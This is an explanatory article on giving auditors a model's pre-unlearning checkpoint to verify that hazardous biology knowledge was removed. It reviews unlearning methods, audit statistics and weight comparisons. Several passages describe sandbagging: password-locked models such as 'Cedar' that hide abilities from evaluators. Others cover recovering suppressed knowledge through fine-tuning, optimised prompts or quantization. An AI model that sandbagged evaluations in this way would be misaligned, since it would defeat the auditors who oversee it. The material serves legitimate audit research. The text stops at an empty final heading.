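# Auditor access to a model's pre-unlearning checkpoint, and the risk of sharing it

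## What the original checkpoint is and why an auditor might ask for it

Machine unlearning alters a trained AI model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. It began as a response to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data, and developers have since applied it to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The developer usually still has the version of the model from just before the change, called the original checkpoint. An outside auditor may well ask for it to test the developer's claim that the knowledge is gone.

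Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 65% on a four-option multiple-choice test of hazardous biology before unlearning and 27% afterward, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The developer asks an auditor to confirm that the knowledge is gone.

Real results are similar. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced what has become the usual test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, instead of the most sensitive facts. The paper's unlearning method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an openly available model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The biology part has 1,273 questions in the version that *ICCU* (2026) describes. On a test of that length, random guessing would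 score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts, so a score of 27% is consistent with random guessing.

A model that knows no virology could still score well above 27%, though, by using ordinary test-taking strategies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that picking the longest option every time gets 46% on the same biology questions. A fall to chance may therefore mean that unlearning disrupted how the model handles such questions, and the auditor still has to find out what happened to the knowledge.

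### Weights, checkpoints and how unlearning works

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model predicts its training text better. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in that process. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short, on a narrower collection of text. All of the model's knowledge is stored in the weights, but not as separate entries that someone could look up and delete, such as one on virology.

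Most unlearning is therefore fine-tuning with an unusual aim. The developer assembles a forget set, the material whose influence should go, and a retain set, the material whose influence should stay. Li and colleagues used biology papers from the PubMed database as their forget set and Wikipedia text as their retain set. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common objective as

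$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ falls as the model does worse on the forget set $D_f$, $\ell_r$ falls as it does better on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about the second relative to the first.

The methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$. Gradient ascent simply runs training backwards: it raises the prediction loss on the forget set, which makes the model less and less likely to produce that text. Nothing tells it when to stop, and it often wrecks the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers, and treats the forget set as a pile of worse ones:

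$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the original checkpoint, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a setting. Once the model being trained is far less likely than the original to produce the text, the loss flattens out and training lowers that probability more slowly. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), also from Li and colleagues, changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an output. It pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction and keeps those for retain-set text near their old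 values. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know".

NPO and RMU both use the original checkpoint as a reference. NPO divides by the original's probabilities, and RMU measures drift from its activations, so a developer that used either method had the original available during unlearning. The developer may also have a commercial reason to keep it, since Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

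Two unlearning methods can leave a model with nearly the same multiple-choice score but very different results when it has to write its own answers. Fan and colleagues applied NPO and RMU separately to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which then scored 28% on the hazard questions after NPO and 27% after RMU. They then had the models write answers instead of choosing a letter, and an automatic judge checked whether each response contained the right answer. The original checkpoint's responses passed 70% of the time, the RMU model's 16% and the NPO model's 2%. The NPO figure partly reflects damage, because that model often produced gibberish and scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for the RMU model.

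### Suppression and removal

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) states that the field's goal is to "erase or suppress" undesirable knowledge. An auditor has to determine which of the two happened. Suppressed knowledge no longer shows in the outputs but can be recovered from the weights with little effort. If the knowledge has been erased, the weights are no more useful for recovering it than those of a model that never had it.

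An experiment in *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tests whether unlearning removes facts or only suppresses them, leaving them in the weights. It unlearns a set of facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until accuracy on them is 0%, then fine-tunes the model on a tenth of that forget set and tests it on the rest. In the worst case, accuracy on the rest rose above 60%. A tenth of the facts can hardly have taught the model most of the others, so much of the forget set must have stayed in the weights.

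A method meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by intention, listing gradient ascent and NPO as meant to remove knowledge and RMU as meant to suppress it. It also reports that no theory guarantees removal by gradient ascent or its variants, and that growing evidence suggests they suppress knowledge in practice. This is less surprising given how small the intervention is. Fan and colleagues ran each method for 125 steps with four examples per step, a tiny amount compared with the text used to train the original model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erasure in networks that had learned logical formulas often left the weights close to their earlier values.

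### The three models in an audit

The definition of removal leans on a model that never had the knowledge, so an audit may involve three models in all.

The *original checkpoint* still holds the targeted knowledge. For a closed model, only the developer has this checkpoint. The question of access doesn't arise in much of the research literature because the experiments start from openly released models like Zephyr or Llama, whose original checkpoints anyone can download. The auditor should get the version from immediately before unlearning, because a comparison with an earlier version would mix the effects of unlearning with those of any other training in between.

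The *unlearned model* is the version the developer makes its claim about. The developer holds the weights, the public may be able to query the model, and in an open release anyone can download the weights.

The *retrained reference* is a model trained in the same way as the original but without the targeted material, so it shows how a model behaves when it has never learned that material. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases the strictest standard, "exact" unlearning, on this reference. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the training data and $D_f$ the part to forget, exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to follow the same distribution as models produced by $A(D \setminus D_f)$, that is, by training from scratch on everything except $D_f$. "Approximate" unlearning only has to come close to this, in the model's weights or its behaviour.

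Behaviour is by far the weaker test. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean text and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable on both Korean and English text. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Ren and colleagues formally define unlearning as bringing a model's output distribution as close as possible to that of a retrained model. The imitating model nearly met that definition, even though its weights still held knowledge of Korean.

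A retrained reference would be very useful to an auditor, but one almost never exists for a large model. The developer would have to find every relevant document in the training data and then pay for the training run again. Lee and colleagues call the labelling alone "often infeasible at scale". Leaving out only the forget set would not be enough, because in hazard work that set is a curated sample of the dangerous topic, and the same knowledge appears in many other documents. A developer that had such a model would also have little reason to deploy the unlearned one instead.

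In a rare exception, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each, with and without text related to biological threats, and released them openly. The keywords for their stronger filter came from the 24,453 documents of the WMDP biology forget set, and the filter removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats far better than models with safeguards added after training.

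Their results also bear on the 27% in the opening case, because the method that produced the lower score was less durable. On multiple-choice questions, models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text, scored slightly lower than the filtered models. But circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when the researchers fine-tuned those models on Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes this stability as the ideal. Harmless fine-tuning should not bring the forgotten content back in a retrained model, whereas unlearned models tend to recover it.

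These models are modest, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the biology test, and they did not aim to match the best models of that size. Their filtered model can't serve as the reference for another company's much larger system, which differs in its data, design and training. An auditor of such a system will normally have only the unlearned model and, if the developer agrees, the original checkpoint. With the original, the auditor can at least check that the 65% was real and measure what the unlearning changed. This is useful evidence, but it does not show that the unlearned model lacks the knowledge.

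### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three depths of access for outside evaluators. The last column of the table below applies them to the original checkpoint.

| Access | What the evaluator can do, after Charnock and colleagues | Use on the original checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
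| Black-box | Query the model and read its outputs; sample other checkpoints and versions without harmlessness training; read raw reasoning; switch safety filters off | Put the same questions to both versions |
| Grey-box | See the probabilities behind each output token and some activations; fine-tune on the evaluator's own data | Fine-tune both versions identically and compare |
| White-box | See and change all activations, gradients and output scores; fine-tune with a custom loss function; inspect the safety filters directly | Compare the two versions' internals throughout |

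They define three Access Levels by combining these depths of access with the information and time an evaluator gets. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. The levels are their interpretation of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In practice, access has often fallen short of AL1. For example, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

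Other checkpoints appear in the black-box row, the shallowest level of access. The developer could therefore keep the original checkpoint's weights on its own servers and let the auditor send it questions. Charnock and colleagues also read the EU code as pointing towards access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, which would include the original checkpoint if unlearning counts as a mitigation. But this kind of question-and-answer evidence was misleading in the Korean experiment, and tests that go beyond it require grey-box or white-box access to both the original and unlearned models.

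With that deeper access, the auditor's interest conflicts with public safety. A retrained reference would be comparatively safe to share, but it hardly ever exists. The original checkpoint nearly always does, so it is the best comparison the auditor can realistically get. It is also the most dangerous file in the audit, because in the opening case it answers 65% of the hazardous questions without any attack, and it would do so equally for the auditor and for anyone who steals or leaks a copy.

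## Showing that knowledge was removed versus showing that it is absent

A developer that says it removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model is claiming that the original checkpoint had the knowledge and that the unlearned model lacks it. The claim that the knowledge is absent concerns only the unlearned model. Only absence matters for the risk of someone misusing that model, because nobody can extract knowledge it doesn't have. An auditor who cares only about absence may still want the original checkpoint, because absence is hard to demonstrate and the original can help show whether a test for it works.

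### What a low score can mean

In the opening case, the unlearned model scores 27% on the biology test. Successful removal would explain that score, but so would three other situations.

A model may lack knowledge after unlearning because it never had it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model, Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and so can't know anything about them. If a developer ran an unlearning procedure on Phi-1.5 and claimed that it had removed knowledge of those authors, the knowledge would be absent, but the procedure would have removed nothing. Something close to this can happen with hazardous knowledge. The paper reports that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with no unlearning, gets 39.9% on the WMDP biology questions, less than the 46% that comes from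 always picking the longest option.

The model may know the material and hide it by sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team of researchers made five models, two of them sandbaggers, and another team had to find those two. One sandbagger, Cedar, was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless the prompt contained a password. The searching team had the weights and 160 person-hours, though it could not train the models in that phase. It concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five fit for deployment.

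A low score may also mean that the test is too weak to find the material in any model. If the questions were so hard that the original checkpoint also scored 27% (an illustrative figure), the auditor could learn nothing from the unlearned model's 27%. Real cases are usually less obvious. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that simple changes in prompting raised accuracy on supposedly unlearned material by up to 1750%. For accuracy to rise that much, it must have started below about 5.4%, so the first test had detected almost none of the material. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books and found that the gap between it and the original model was narrower on trivia questions.

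Testing the original checkpoint as well separates some of these situations from each other:

| Actual situation | Original's score | Unlearned model's score | Is the knowledge absent? | Did unlearning remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model ever had the knowledge | Low | Low | Yes | No |
| The test is too weak to find it | Low | Low | Unknown | Unknown |
| The unlearned model hides it | High | Low | No | No |
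| Unlearning worked | High | Low | Yes | Yes |

If the pre-unlearning checkpoint scores high on a test, neither a weak test nor a lack of prior knowledge can explain the unlearned model's low score. But the comparison doesn't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only hid it, because the unlearned model would get the same score either way.

### The argument for the original checkpoint

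Spelled out, the case for giving an auditor the original runs as follows.

1. A pass (the test finds none of the targeted knowledge) means little unless the test would probably have failed a model that still had the knowledge.
2. The original checkpoint has the knowledge, so a high score there shows that the test can detect it.
3. If the test detects the knowledge in the original, it would also detect it in the unlearned model, supposing it were still there.
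4. So a pass by the unlearned model is good evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, shows how much depends on the test's power to detect. Let $p$ be the auditor's probability, before testing, that the knowledge remains in the unlearned model. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the chance that the test finds the knowledge if it does remain. Assume for now that a model without the knowledge always passes. Then

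$$P(\text{remains} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

As an illustration, an auditor might start with a 50% probability that the knowledge remains. If the test detects remaining knowledge 30% of the time, a pass lowers that probability to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. If the test detects it 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. An auditor who doesn't know whether the detection rate $d$ is 30% or 95% can't tell how much a pass should lower the probability. Running the test on the original checkpoint is one way to find out, because that checkpoint serves as a positive control, a case known to contain what the test looks for.

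But one original provides only one known case, which can't establish a detection rate of 95%. If a test catches every one of $n$ independent known cases, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the detection rate is at least $0.05^{1/n}$. This lower bound is 5% for one case and about 90% for 30, and it reaches 95% only at 59. The bound also assumes that the known cases resemble the model under audit.

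In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used control models to test 12 common unlearning metrics. They trained 30 small models on a set of TOFU facts, presented as biographies, question-and-answer pairs, paraphrases and other forms, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. They then measured how well each metric told the two groups apart by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A useless metric gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 metrics ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with the expected one, got 0.79, which means many models that had never seen the facts scored as high as models that had. More papers are now using this kind of check. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies it to models that handle images as well as text, and *Measuring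 the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.971 for a metric based on a model's internals.

An auditor could use a metric that did well in these trials without needing the original checkpoint, but the trial models learned invented facts in a short, recent bout of fine-tuning, whereas a large model learns virology over the whole of its training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that the outcome of unlearning depends on when the model learned the forget set, and that unlearning is slowest right after the model learns it. That result doesn't cover methods that also train on a retain set, as those used on hazardous knowledge generally do, but it is a reason to prefer the original checkpoint as a control, since it acquired its knowledge the way the audited model did.

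### When the test finds only open knowledge

The main objection is to step 3. The original model answers hazardous questions freely, while any hazardous knowledge left in the unlearned model is suppressed. A test that easily detects the knowledge in the original may miss it when it is suppressed. The auditor would then measure a high detection rate on the original that doesn't apply to the model under audit.

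Cedar, for example, would have passed an ordinary question-and-answer test that had been successfully validated on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Dorna and colleagues found a similar gap in their metrics. Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers, best separated their two groups. But when they took unlearned models that Truth Ratio had cleared and retrained them on the forget set, the metric scored 0.43 on a scale where 1 means that the cleared models regained the facts no faster than a model that had never seen them. So the metric that best detected open knowledge had cleared many models in which the knowledge was only suppressed.

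Taylor and colleagues barred the searching team from working out which original models the five had come from, because a model that does far worse than its original on general tasks is an obvious suspect. That clue doesn't help in an unlearning audit, where the developer has announced a drop in performance and both sides expect one. The rules of the contest also excluded models that had genuinely lost an ability, by requiring benign models to score no more than five percentage points below their originals. The researchers explain that they would not have needed this limit if they could have reliably verified that a model had genuinely lost a capability, which is what an unlearning audit has to do.

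There is a reply to the objection, but it requires more than permission to put questions to the original. If the auditor can fine-tune the original, they can make a deliberately suppressed copy and see whether the test catches it. The procedure would look like this, with illustrative scores:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original to answer hazardous questions like a much weaker model, unless the prompt contains a password.
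2. Ask the questions with the password. A score near 65% confirms that the copy still has the knowledge.
3. Ask them without it. A score near 27% confirms that the copy looks like the unlearned model from outside.
4. Run the audit's real test on the copy, without the password. If the copy passes, the test is too weak for a pass by the unlearned model to count.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced password-locked models to check whether a method of drawing out a model's abilities works on an ability known to be there. The researchers locked models on tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and answering MMLU questions, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of that performance,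 while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, however many the researchers used. An auditor of hazardous knowledge might well have only mediocre demonstrations, and trying them on a suppressed copy would show how much they weaken the test.

The contest with Cedar shows how such a control can distinguish good tests from bad ones. After reading transcripts and trying prompts, the searching team put the probability that Cedar was sandbagging at 25%. Once the rules let the team train the models, training on one correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores so sharply that the team raised its estimate to 96%. An auditor who had tried both approaches on a model like Cedar beforehand would have known not to trust the transcripts and prompts.

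But a suppressed copy represents only the kind of suppression its maker put in. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock can be a simple rule added on top of intact abilities, whereas abilities hidden for other reasons may depend on context in far more complicated ways. They also found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning. RMU, which alters activations, may leave knowledge in yet another state. A careful auditor would therefore make several copies, suppressed in different ways, and include some that are hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging models were harder to detect when trained to match a real weaker model's outputs than when trained on the answers of a model told to underperform.

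An auditor doesn't strictly need the original for this and could use openly available models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. But the original provides a control with the same design, size and biological knowledge as the model under audit, so there is less reason to doubt that the result carries over. Each suppressed copy of the original contains everything the original does, so it needs the same protection.

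### Why the original is only half of the comparison

Even a perfect set of positive controls doesn't show what result the test gives on a model that lacks the knowledge. Some tests give a positive result whether or not the model has it.

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case. It examines a method that adds a few optimised numerical inputs, called soft tokens, to a prompt to draw out a particular text. Other researchers had used this method to argue that unlearned models still held what they had supposedly forgotten. Chen and colleagues measured how many soft tokens it took to obtain TOFU answers from Llama-2-7B-chat. The plain model, which had never seen TOFU, needed 3.07 on average. A version trained on TOFU needed 2.95, and versions that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods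 needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. Without the plain model's result, the similar figures for the trained and unlearned versions would suggest that unlearning had achieved almost nothing. With ten soft tokens, the method could even make a model produce random strings of over 400 characters.

An auditor with only the original checkpoint and the unlearned model would have wrongly concluded here that the knowledge remained after unlearning. The test finds the knowledge in the original, as it should in a positive control, and finds it about as easily in the unlearned model. The error becomes apparent only when the auditor also tests the model that never saw the material, which serves as a negative control, a case known to lack what the test looks for.

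In Bayes' rule this requires one more quantity, the false-alarm rate $f$: the chance that the test reports knowledge in a model that lacks it. The probabilities after a pass and after a fail become

$$P(\text{remains} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}, \qquad P(\text{remains} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)f}$$

If the starting point is still 50% and the detection rate $d$ is still 95%, but $f$ is 90% (all illustrative), a fail raises the auditor's estimate from 50% to only 51%. When $f$ equals $d$, as it roughly did for soft tokens, no result changes the estimate. Positive controls give information about $d$ but not $f$.

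Tests that involve training or heavily optimised prompts are especially prone to false alarms, because they can teach the model the knowledge they are meant to detect. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy on other, unseen questions rose significantly, which they attributed to accidental patterns in the questions. They also showed that a prompt can carry answers. An earlier study had used an optimised string of 100 tokens to raise an unlearned model's biology score to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimated that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 bits in the answers it produced. In the sandbagging contest, training exposed Cedar but also raised the scores of some honest models, and the searching team classified two of the five models correctly.

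The formal definitions of unlearning have the negative control built in. The standard one borrows its form from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. With $A$, $D$ and $D_f$ as in the definition of exact unlearning, let $U$ be the unlearning procedure. $U$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if there is some reference procedure $\bar{A}$, which sees only the remaining data, such that for every choice of $D_f$ and every set $S$ of possible models

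$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\bar{A}(D \setminus D_f) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, whatever feature of the finished model someone examines, that feature must be nearly as likely in a model that never saw the forget set as in one that saw it and then unlearned it. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows for small exceptions. If both are zero the two kinds of model are indistinguishable. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ one probability can be at most 1.11 times the other, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ it can be 148 times the other.

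The original checkpoint, $A(D)$, appears in this definition only as an input to the unlearning procedure, so a model does not meet the definition any better by being very different from the original. Dorna and colleagues found that one method, a variant of gradient ascent, made models forget so aggressively that their behaviour moved away from that of the retrained reference. Judged only by distance from the original, those models would have seemed the most successful.

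Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned the definition into a test that puts a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. In each run they trained a model on a random half of a pool of candidate examples. They unlearned that half, then tried to tell from the unlearned model alone which candidates had been used in training. Random guessing would get half of them right. If their guesses do reliably better, they can calculate, with 95% confidence, a value that $\varepsilon$ must exceed.

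On CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images, the bound for gradient ascent on a randomly chosen forget set was 79.5. A ratio of $e^{79.5}$ is more than $10^{34}$, so the two kinds of model were easy to tell apart. The worst result, 142.5, came from a method whose mathematical guarantee covers only a simpler class of training problems than those of neural networks. Two methods whose guarantees do cover neural networks had very small bounds, one of them close to zero.

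A low bound doesn't prove removal, though, because the auditing method may be too weak to detect a failure. For one certified method, the audit's bound stayed near zero even when the guarantee was loosened to $\varepsilon = 100{,}000$, which promises practically nothing. On two simpler problems, where theory allows a closer check, the audit gave bounds of about 1 and 11 for a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 100$.

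Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained their own models, so they didn't need anyone's original checkpoint. For each uncertified method, they used 50 runs of training and unlearning to calibrate the guesses and 10 more to test them. That many runs are feasible for a small image classifier but not for a modern language model, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes. The result also describes the unlearning procedure across many runs, whereas the auditor in the opening case has to judge one particular model.

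That auditor needs a cheaper negative control. One option is a different model that lacks the knowledge, such as one of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released, but a poorly matched model can give misleading results. In the sandbagging contest, the searching team could compare the five models with a small, trusted one. That model happened to be unusually good at noughts and crosses, succeeding 97% of the time, so larger models that weren't sandbagging looked as if they were.

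The auditor can also run the same test on questions about invented organisms or techniques, written in the style of the hazardous ones. No model can have known the answers, so if the test "recovers" them, the test itself is supplying them. This check needs only the unlearned model and would have exposed the soft-token method at once. However, the false-alarm rate it measures is only a lower limit on the rate for real questions. A model that never learned the hazardous material could still work out part of a real answer from general biology, but not an invented one, so it would do better on the real questions.

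## Comparing the weights of the two models

An auditor who has both sets of weights can compare them directly to see how much unlearning changed them, instead of relying on questions put to the model. If the unlearned weights are very close to the originals, the procedure may have changed too little to destroy any knowledge. Researchers have two ways to measure this difference, and both require the original checkpoint.

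The *L2 distance* is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many dimensions as the model has weights (also called parameters):

$$\|\theta_u-\theta_o\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{o,i})^2}$$

Here $\theta_o$ is the original model's weights and $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model's. For example, a model with three parameters might have weights (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) before unlearning and (0.8, −1.2, 1.6) after. The differences are 0.3, 0 and −0.4, and their squares add up to 0.25, so the distance is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. A developer could in principle report this one number without releasing either set of weights.

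*Linear mode connectivity* concerns what lies between the two models. The auditor averages their weights in steps,

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_o+t\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

and tests the model at each step. Halfway along, the three-parameter example becomes (0.65, −1.2, 1.8). If performance holds up all the way, the two models are linearly connected. If it collapses somewhere in between, a barrier separates them. The formal version, which Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use, is that a path has no barrier if the loss at every $t$ is at most $(1-t)$ times the loss at one end plus $t$ times the loss at the other. Earlier work that they cite found that linearly connected models tend to rely on the same internal mechanisms.

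### Distance and relearning in image classifiers

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested whether these measures predict the return of forgotten material. They used two small image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, with about 11 and 21 million parameters. They trained them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The models and datasets were small enough for them to retrain a model as a reference.

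Their forget set in the main experiment was 500 atypical pictures of airplanes, a tenth of the class. A second version used 500 atypical pictures from all classes, and the CIFAR-100 version used atypical apples. The choice matters because a retrained reference recognises an ordinary airplane without having seen that picture, so unlearning it has no measurable effect. The reference classified less than 50% of the atypical airplanes correctly.

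The researchers gave each unlearning method 100 epochs (passes through the data). They then fine-tuned the unlearned models for ten epochs on the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images mixed in, and measured accuracy on the other forgotten images. They compared ten existing or simple methods with three of their own. The table shows the methods most relevant to the argument, with the researchers' own in the last three rows.

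| Method | What it does | Distance from the original | Forgotten accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Relabeling | Trains on forget images with random labels | Short | Almost all came back |
| SCRUB | Pushes outputs on forget images away from the original's | Short | Almost all came back |
| Circuit Breakers | Pushes activations on forget images away from the original's | Short | Almost all came back |
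| Catastrophic Forgetting, L1-Sparse | Fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights | Longer | Part came back |
| Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) | Trains the halfway model to fail, which creates a barrier | Fairly short | More came back than in the two rows below |
| Weight Distortion | Adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set | Very long | Little came back |
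| Weight Dist Reg | Fine-tunes on the retain set with a reward for distance | Very long | Little came back |

The models whose weights stayed close to the original's were the ones that later regained accuracy on the forgotten data, to nearly 100% in the worst cases. Membership inference, a common test on outputs, did not detect this. It uses a model's loss to predict whether an image was in the training data, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing. It scored 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 53.2% on the Weight Distortion model, so the SCRUB model looked marginally better even though it relearned easily.

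Connectivity mostly agreed with L2 distance. A barrier separated the original model from the retrained reference and from the models produced by Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse, but not from the SCRUB model. CBFT was the exception. It produced the largest barrier while moving the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning less well than the two methods that moved the weights a long way. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore judge L2 distance the more reliable predictor of resistance to relearning, but that judgment depends heavily on CBFT, which did resist relearning well on CIFAR-100.

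The results are also less clear for the larger classifier, ResNet-34. Siddiqui and colleagues reused their ResNet-18 settings for it. In their appendix, they first report that Weight Dist Reg became susceptible to relearning on ResNet-34, but a few lines later they list it among the robust methods. They plot distances only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Moving the weights farther from the pre-unlearning checkpoint lowered test accuracy. After one epoch of Catastrophic Forgetting, which had not yet unlearned anything, the CIFAR-10 model classified 93.8% of test images correctly. Its accuracy was 88.2% after 100 epochs of that method and 86.0% after 100 epochs of Weight Distortion. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the retrained reference scored 87.3%, SCRUB 85.8%, Weight Dist Reg 83.7% and Weight Distortion 83.2%. Across the experiments, the methods that best resisted relearning had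 the lowest test accuracy. A company selling a general-purpose model would not readily accept such losses, so auditors should expect mostly short distances between the two models' weights.

### How much carries over to language models

These are small image classifiers that forgot particular pictures, whereas a language model is supposed to lose a whole field of knowledge. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on language models, and the closest work, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), disputes the use of L2 distance. A large distance can falsely suggest robustness when the edits change weights that matter for the retain set, and a small one can miss a robust edit to the weights that matter for the forget set. In the three-parameter example, suppose the hazardous knowledge depends only on the third weight. Moving the first weight by 0.5 gives the same distance as moving the third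 by 0.5, but only moving the third affects the knowledge. The paper proposes the forget-retain alignment gap instead, which scores how far the change concentrates on the weights that matter for the forget set and leaves the others alone. This score still requires the original checkpoint because it is calculated from the same weight differences.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports a weaker form of the claim. They took language models in which unlearning had suppressed a skill, multiplied the weights by $1-\alpha$ and added random noise in proportion to $\alpha$. They then repaired the damage by training each model to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The resulting models resisted relearning better when $\alpha$ was larger. Even $\alpha=0.2$ noticeably helped a model that had unlearned a language, but resistance in one that had unlearned arithmetic improved meaningfully only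 from about $\alpha=0.55$. Similar amounts of damage thus gave different protection depending on what had been unlearned, which makes a universal pass mark for distance unlikely.

Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantizing a language model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, was enough to bring back unlearned knowledge. Quantization recovered nothing in their own image classifiers. They suspect that unlearning changes each weight of a large model so little that rounding returns it to its old value. For example, a weight that goes from 0.500 to 0.503 becomes 0.50 again at two decimals. If they are right, a very short distance between the weights before and after unlearning is a more serious warning sign in a language model than in a classifier.

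Connectivity has had more attention. Cheng and Amiri mixed the weights of original and unlearned language models at 16 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, using MUSE, a benchmark that covers books and news. The mixed models behaved much like the original for a good part of the way, and then forgetting set in. Their ability to reproduce the forgotten text word for word declined first, and their knowledge of its content declined later. The researchers call this "first suppress, then unlearn", but the changes may not have happened in that order during training, which need not follow a straight line. The result does show that a model can be some distance from the original, directly toward the unlearned model, and still behave much like the original.

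They also found that connection is a poor guide to leakage. Along a smooth path between two models unlearned by RMU on the news text, scores on the forget and retain sets barely changed. But a measure of how much the model leaks about its training data, which is best near zero, varied between −100 and +100.

### Copying parameters back

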